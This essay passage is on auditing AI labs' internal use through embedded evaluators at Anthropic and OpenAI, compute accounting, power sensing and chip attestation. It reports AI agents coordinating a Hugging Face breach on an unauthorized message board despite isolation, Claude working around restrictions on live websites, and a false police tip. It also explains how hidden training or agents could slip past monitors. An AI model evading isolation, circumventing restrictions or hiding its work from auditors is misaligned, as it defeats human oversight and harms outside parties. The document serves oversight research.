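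Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. This rationale is reasonable for a description of a new training method, but it is very broad. Almost any detailed evidence that AI speeds up research could help a competitor do the same, so a company would have more reason to redact the evidence the stronger it was.

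The missing evidence matters especially because, as METR acknowledges, much of it had several plausible interpretations. Two experts who saw the same records might reach different conclusions, and an outsider couldn't check whose reasoning was better. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic could reduce this problem without publishing its secrets by showing the unredacted evidence to a second assessor, who would write an opinion before reading METR's.

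### One claim in two versions

During the assessment, METR also had access to a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so it could compare what the company had told different readers. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

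METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so an auditor could not call it false. But its wording was vague and sounded more certain than the private text. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could describe a factor of 1.3 as well as 1.97. Someone deciding whether to prepare for faster AI progress might respond differently to "below two" than to "about two, and possibly more".

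METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When a company's estimate is close to a threshold, an auditor should ask for the estimate and its range, not just the company's judgment about which side of the threshold it is on.

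### Employee-like access at Anthropic

An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access to some of its systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and an assessor who receives only the model can't examine those controls.

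In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and a workspace, and that their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, but gives METR broader access and rights to publish.

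Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only within predefined categories of sensitive information, a narrower right than it had over the eleven-week assessment. But Anthropic decides whether something falls within a category, and it considers information about computing and training commercially sensitive. If one of the categories covers all information about training, Anthropic could still remove much of the same evidence. A better test of the new terms will be how much of the most informative evidence readers can see in METR's next report.

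An assessor with access to an organization's tools can still test the wrong thing. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, has pointed out that an agent consists of a model and the software around it, and that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An assessor who tests an internal model in a plain chat window could therefore underestimate what the company's agents can do with it.

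### Four narrower pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-like access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. All four can publish findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the scope of each pilot in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the assessors have also published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

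| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models secretly work against their developers, including during internal use | Selected models and versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behavior, some researchers | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations |
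| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Samples of saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its own findings |
| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behavior | A handful of models, selected tests, a large number of transcripts, safety documents | A report on released models only |

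METR is also discussing a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

These pilots could produce strong evidence about particular models, but none of them covers everything OpenAI runs internally. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, has described the access as deep, and as covering some of OpenAI researchers' most sensitive tools and models. That can be true even if the access covers very little of what OpenAI runs. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House Accord, but not Altman's promise.

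Apollo's pilot bears most directly on internal use. One claim it will assess is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". How strongly the evidence supports this claim depends on what the search could detect. If Apollo examined only the behavior that OpenAI's monitors had flagged, it could check whether those flags were correct, but not what the monitors had missed. To estimate that, it would also need a random sample of unflagged sessions, and it would need to know which internal sessions the monitors did not cover.

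Transluce will be able to examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will see them.

Transluce can request more access during the pilot and will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is more informative than a general statement that access was limited. For example, if Transluce reported that OpenAI had refused to provide a list of internal models, readers would know not to assume that the assessment covered all of them.

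### When an OpenAI employee tells an assessor something

Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless it can establish that information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it.

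Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one team ran agents for a week in October with monitoring switched off. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and, if it finds one, report it, subject to redaction. If it doesn't have access to those records, it can ask OpenAI to attest to what happened. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish that it declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

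This rule is partly sound, because auditors should corroborate what one employee tells them. But an auditor would normally be free to report a statement and note that it is uncorroborated, and METR's report on Anthropic included researchers' differing explanations for the speed-up. OpenAI can keep the statement itself out of the report by refusing to attest.

The approval rule may do more damage because it affects what assessors hear in the first place. An engineer who wants to report a problem to them would have to accept that OpenAI will know about the conversation before it starts. Approved employees may also have less to report if OpenAI picks people who designed the controls rather than people who work around them.

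Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. She argued that talking to staff helps assessors discover what they are missing. Slack would also help with this, because it records what employees told one another before an assessor asked. But it contains private and irrelevant conversations too, so a company might reasonably limit searches to work channels and particular dates.

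OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. OpenAI still decides which employees they can speak to. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

### Two accounts of incidents

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had breached Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes how the agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorized shared message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 700 of them found a way to communicate, according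 to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

The incident shows why auditors should be careful about treating agents as separate users. A log sorted by agent might contain 700 apparently independent sessions, none of which looks like a hack. The investigators could see the coordination because they could read the agents' transcripts together.

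Reed (2026), in *METR Probes Six-Day Hugging Face Incident Investigation*, reports that the investigation covered tens of thousands of agents and over a thousand transcripts. That is a lot for three people to cover in six days, but they may have left much of the activity unread. If there were 20,000 agents with one transcript each, and 20 of those agents had done something else of concern, investigators who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have about a 36 percent chance of missing all 20. The investigators probably chose transcripts that looked relevant, which works better than random sampling for reconstructing a known incident but is a poor way to estimate how often agents misbehave.

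The investigation concerned the agents' behavior and reasoning. Determining whether OpenAI's staff had received warnings or approved the agents' permissions requires different records, such as security tickets and design documents.

Companies also report incidents themselves. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

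In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The site had marked the tip as spam, so nobody there seems to have alerted anyone.

As with the IRS's late inventory entries, the delay means the list may be incomplete. If two months is typical, Anthropic's account of 9 October probably omits many incidents from after early August. An auditor should ask when each incident happened and when it was discovered, then request an updated list a few months later. The police have their own copy of the tip, but to ask other website owners for such evidence, the auditor needs to know which sites the agents visited, and Anthropic's log is still the best source for that.

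### Whether the assessors are independent

The financial arrangements are less worrying than they might have been. METR took no payment for its assessment at Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, although OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing. Anthropic's criteria for independent evaluators include holding no equity in the company. OpenAI's published protocols cover conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods.

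Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He describes the pilot as much like contract work for OpenAI. Turning OpenAI down is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire might get another offer one day, so it has a reason not to embarrass OpenAI. Goodfire's work may still achieve its main purpose, which is to help OpenAI make its models safer.

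Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw if it followed the same rules.

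These ties exist because the people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them have often worked or studied with the people who build them. METR can manage the problem in part by assigning staff who have no close ties to the lab and by publishing the rules it uses, but it can do little about the small number of qualified people.

Dependence on access is harder to manage than friendship. METR needs the labs' permission for this kind of work and also uses the access and computing credits that companies provide for its other research. METR stands by its conclusions from the four-company pilot, but it acknowledged that working relationships had influenced its decisions. It pushed back only on redactions it considered fairly important, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

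METR's published work gives some reason to believe that METR is not just trying to please Anthropic. In May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence and that a warning threshold might already have been crossed. Both times, however, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded assessor concludes that a lab should stop using a model its research depends on.

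Anthropic compares its arrangement with that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise, but a bank, unlike a lab, cannot end its examiners' access. Anthropic has set 15 December 2026 as its target for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A law that gave assessors a right to stay would answer the objection about revocable access better than any improvement in the contracts. In the meantime, a lab could agree to publish the date and reason whenever an assessor leaves or is asked to leave.

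## Checking a lab's account against its computing capacity

Embedded assessors mostly see what a lab agrees to show them. *Compute accounting* starts from a limit the lab can't choose. Models run on chips, and a chip can do only so much work in a day, so the computing a lab declares for training, serving customers and internal use should add up to roughly what its chips did. If much of the chips' work is unaccounted for, the lab has either made a mistake or left something out. For the same reason, the broker's auditor started from the full list of service accounts instead of the AI inventory.

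### From chips to a remainder

The auditor first counts the chips, using purchase records, cloud contracts and visits to data centers. The date of the count matters because capacity grows fast. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. The company then spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). The second figure may include more kinds of spending, but an auditor who compared June's workloads with September's chips would probably find a lot of capacity that seemed unaccounted for only because the dates didn't match.

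The next step is to measure *utilization*, a word with two meanings. A chip can be busy all day and still perform only 30 percent of the arithmetic in its specifications, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Compute accounting needs the second figure, the share of peak arithmetic. The total for a period is then

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds.

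*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) takes this formula from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) and suggests checking the result against the chip-hours a cloud provider billed.

The auditor then converts each declared workload into operations. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per *active parameter* (a number in the model that it uses for a given token) to read or write one token, and about six to train on one. The auditor subtracts the operations for all declared workloads from the total to get the remainder.

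### A lab with 100,000 chips

Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 30 percent utilization. Together they perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations a day. Each of the lab's declared models has 100 billion active parameters.

| Declared work on an average day in June | Quantity | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 1.7 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10^24 |
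| Customers' requests | 3.5 trillion tokens | 0.7 × 10^24 |
| Research experiments | Several hundred small runs | 0.5 × 10^24 |
| Internal agents | 0.5 trillion tokens | 0.1 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 2.3 × 10^24 |

The remainder is 0.3 × 10^24 operations, or 11 percent of the total. Almost all of this suspicious-looking remainder comes from an error in the utilization figure, which the auditor took to be 30 percent but was actually 27 percent.

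A much smaller remainder could still hide a lot of AI use. One percent of the lab's daily total is 2.6 × 10^22 operations. At 2 × 10^11 operations per token, that is enough for 130 billion tokens, or about 30,000 agents writing 50 tokens a second all day.

This estimate is generous because chips generating text often run well below 30 percent utilization. At 5 percent, the agents' 1,000 chips could still support about 5,000 agents. If each agent also read ten tokens for every token it wrote, that number would fall to about 450. Even 450 agents working around the clock could do a great deal of research, and an auditor could miss the 1,000 chips running them because no auditor can measure the utilization of 100,000 chips to within 1 percent.

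Secret training is easier to find. A training run of 10^26 operations, spread over 90 days, would use 43 percent of this lab's capacity, and the lab would have to invent an equally large workload to account for that use.

But the largest labs have far more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. At 30 percent utilization and the H100's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic, that fleet could perform 10^26 operations in about 27 hours. Spread over 90 days, the same secret run would use 1.2 percent of the fleet's capacity at that utilization. So compute accounting catches only training runs that are large relative to the lab's fleet, and a run of 10^26 operations is no longer large for OpenAI.

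An auditor inside the lab can get better results by reconciling chip-hours before reconciling operations. In the example, 100,000 chips provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and the scheduling system should assign each of those hours to a job, to idle time or to repairs. The assigned hours should add up to almost exactly 2.4 million. The job labels then become the weak point. The lab writes them itself, so undeclared agents could run for months in a job called "experiments".

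*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that labs report how they divide their compute among several stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal model use and serving customers. It rates this as moderately to highly feasible because labs probably track compute closely to control costs, and it expects categorizing the uses to be the main difficulty. Anthropic has published some such figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of the company's R&D compute between 13 and 20 July. Anthropic chose the week and the categories. It plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such figures, and they could start by checking a sample of the jobs labeled "experiments".

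### What cloud providers know

Cloud companies own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. These companies bill for the chips, so they have their own records of how many each lab had and when, which are some of the best evidence outside the lab's control.

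Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, with duties such as keeping records, verifying customers' identities and accounting for compute. Much of this would need little new technology. An auditor could ask providers to confirm the lab's chip-hours directly, but would have to ask every provider because a lab could spread its work among several. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore predicts that providers would need a platform for sharing information.

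Billing records can show that a lab rented 50,000 chips in June, but not which model ran on them or who used it. Some providers also have a financial interest in a lab's success, because they earn a share of the revenue when they offer its models to their own customers. The method doesn't work for Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceX, whose AI teams get their chips from the parent company. For these labs, an auditor would have to rely more on chip makers' sales records, electricity meters and inspections.

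China already counts computing capacity this way, though for planning rather than auditing labs. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes quarterly reports from operators, random inspections of at least a tenth of machine rooms, and checks of electricity and traffic meters. The paper notes that the results show how much compute a region has, but they would not reveal what anybody did with it. Random inspections also can't select a room that is missing from the list, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat.

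Without the providers' records, outsiders have to work from disclosures and leaks. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's chip count from the company's statement that it used 1.9 gigawatts of power, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million chips. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, gave 1.64 million, so two fairly different methods agree well.

The capacity and spending figures agree less well for Anthropic. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year. The memo's estimate may also be unreliable because it came from a competitor. An auditor with invoices from Amazon and Google could probably resolve the discrepancy in a day.

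### A test of outside estimates

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates of a lab's training compute against information from the lab itself. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train.

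Vladimir Nesov, who had published a guess that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations, responded within hours in a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. If those models are among the "most" that Kaplan describes, the guess was at least three times too high. Nesov now thinks that Anthropic may have used a slower number format and about half the chip capacity he had assumed. He also points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations, because Kaplan's description covers only "most" models.

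Such estimates can go wrong partly because they rely on guesses about how a lab divided its computing capacity. *my picture of the present in ai* estimates about 10^27 operations for Mythos by assuming 300 megawatts of chips, 40 percent utilization and three months of training. A lab's total capacity is fairly well known, but the 300 megawatts and the three months are guesses. An auditor of internal use is trying to find out how the lab actually divided that capacity. Kaplan's statement therefore gives much more reason to doubt estimates of single training runs than Epoch's counts of chips.

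Overestimating training compute also makes undeclared use harder to notice. If an outsider's budget includes 3 × 10^26 operations for a run that took 10^26, the other 2 × 10^26 wrongly appear to be accounted for. That would be enough for more than 600,000 agents, using a model with 100 billion active parameters, to each write 50 tokens a second for a year. In reality, much of the difference probably went to experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, for which Kaplan says compute remains very important. Some also went to models the public has never seen. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, the article's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, which a budget based on released models would miss.

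Kaplan's figures are Anthropic's statement about itself. Anthropic filed to sell shares in October, and investors like to hear that a company trains good models cheaply. But IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. He also supports lowering the threshold for regulation to 10^25 operations, and expects this could affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Both points make the figures more believable, and an embedded assessor with access to the training records could confirm them.

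### Recognizing work by its electrical signature

*Workload classification* means estimating what kind of job a chip is doing from its behavior. Training alternates between calculating and updating the model, which produces a different pattern of power use and memory traffic from *inference*, or running a finished model. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that classifiers were accurate when cloud customers cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

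*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarizes two studies of such tests, in which classifiers reached 97 and 98 percent accuracy. Some disguises that the classifiers had not been trained on lowered detection to 43 percent in one study and to between 48 and 88 percent in the other. The latter study restored detection to at least 98 percent with a second test that looked for each update of the model.

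Kimpson tried a different method that needs no examples of cheating. He clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip did only permitted work. A program then flagged anything that didn't resemble those recordings. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

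The method depends heavily on the first recordings, which set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training. It also raised no false alarms, so the auditor would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The experiment used one chip and a very small model, and it did not test an operator that adjusted its disguise to the detector.

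A more basic problem for an audit of internal use is that Kimpson was looking for hidden training. A lab that declares customer service but also secretly runs agents on the same chips is doing inference in both cases, so the current would probably look much the same.

A power meter also cannot establish how much work took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how many operations a dishonest operator could hide without making the total energy use look too high. The operator can choose number formats or values that take less energy to multiply, so the same amount of energy can support very different amounts of arithmetic. From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, they found that power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may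 use a faster format than the declared work. This is a worst case that the hardware might not reach, but they found a way to hide at least 0.41 of capacity in practice.

With all the extra restrictions they considered, including letting the auditor repeat the declared work, the bound fell to 5.9 percent of peak capacity. The lab with 100,000 chips runs at 30 percent of its peak, so 5.9 percent of peak would still be about a fifth of its total work.

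### Evidence from the chips themselves

*Hardware attestation* would let an auditor verify which model a chip ran. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip loads a program and a model, it calculates a hash of them and signs the hash with the key. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the model the lab declared. A different model, or the same model with its safeguards trained away, would produce a different hash.

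*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an early scheme of this general kind for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs. Each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in the chip's memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. The lab would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced the model in the snapshot, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could collect a large number of unmonitored chips. The scheme was designed for training, but a snapshot could also identify a model that was running without being trained, which makes the idea useful for finding undeclared agents.

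Some current chips can attest to their own firmware and settings, but this is much less than certifying every workload. Kimpson and colleagues state that the tamper-resistant monitoring software such schemes need does not yet exist. The lab or its cloud provider also physically holds the chips, and a determined owner might extract a key.

An auditor can check declared work without trusting the chip by re-running a sample of it. The auditor picks a logged request at random, runs it again on the declared model with the same settings and random seed, and compares the answers. If the lab declared a small model but used a large one, the answers should differ. If 299 re-runs all match, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that the declared model produced more than 99 percent of the logged answers, provided that an answer from a different model would never match.

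That last condition is difficult to meet. Computers round off numbers, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results, occasionally enough to change a word in the output. The auditor needs either software that fixes the order or a rule for how much difference to accept. Cryptographic proofs might one day replace the re-run, but Kimpson and colleagues cite work showing that a "hollow" model can pass some of them with little computation. Re-running also covers only logged requests.

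To find undeclared work, the auditor can select chips at random, instead of log entries, and compare the model in each chip's memory with the schedule. If undeclared agents occupy 1,000 of the 100,000 chips all day, 299 checks at random times have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those chips. If the agents run for only an hour a day, the same chance requires about 7,200 checks. This method could reveal a 1 percent discrepancy that subtraction would miss. An embedded assessor could try it now with the lab's administrative tools, but the lab controls those tools and could stop the agents if it had advance warning.

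| Method | What it adds | What it could miss | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | An independent count of chip-hours | Which model ran, and for whom | Records exist; sharing them needs consent or a law |
| Workload classification | Whether a chip was training | Undeclared inference, new disguises | Laboratory tests |
| Power readings | A rough limit on total work | Work in cheaper number formats | Laboratory tests |
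| Re-running samples | Which model produced a logged answer | Anything the lab did not log | Possible for some models; exact matches are difficult |
| Hardware attestation | Which model each chip ran | Chips outside the scheme, extracted keys | Needs new chip software and independent attacks on it |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) combines methods like these in six layers. Some are on the chip, some are in separate equipment, and some depend on people, such as whistleblower programs. A lab that altered its chips' software could still be caught by the power sensor or reported by the engineers who made the change.

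*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another off-chip layer, in which the auditor would hash and timestamp all data entering or leaving a data center. The lab would later have to show that its declared work matched that traffic. Agents that worked only on code stored inside the data center would send out much less data for the auditor to match.

### Cost, secrecy and security

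Asking a cloud provider for a lab's chip-hours would take little effort, but putting sensors on every chip would produce a lot of data and, more seriously, many false alarms. Kimpson's sensor took about 200,000 readings a second, or some 35 gigabytes a day. If one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours were typical, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day. Monitoring a random 300 chips would reduce that to around 800, which is still too many to investigate by hand. The method would need a far lower false-alarm rate before anyone could use it across a data center.

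Labs have good reason to keep their breakdown of compute by project secret, because competitors could use it to see which ideas a lab is investing in. Some of those competitors are also suppliers. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from Google and SpaceX. But this is a stronger reason not to publish the breakdown than not to show it to an assessor. The assessor could publish only the share of compute that the declared work doesn't explain, with a margin of error, for example 3 percent of chip-hours, give or take 2 percentage points.

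The security objection is harder to answer. Snapshots contain the model, and re-running a request requires a copy of it, so an assessor who took either away would create a new target for thieves. Sensors and network taps add equipment that an attacker might compromise, and a full list of data centers and their contents would interest foreign intelligence services. The safest arrangement is to keep the snapshots and do the re-runs inside the lab's data center, on machines that both sides have inspected, and to let only hashes and results leave the building. This protects the model, but the auditor then has to trust a machine in a building the lab controls.
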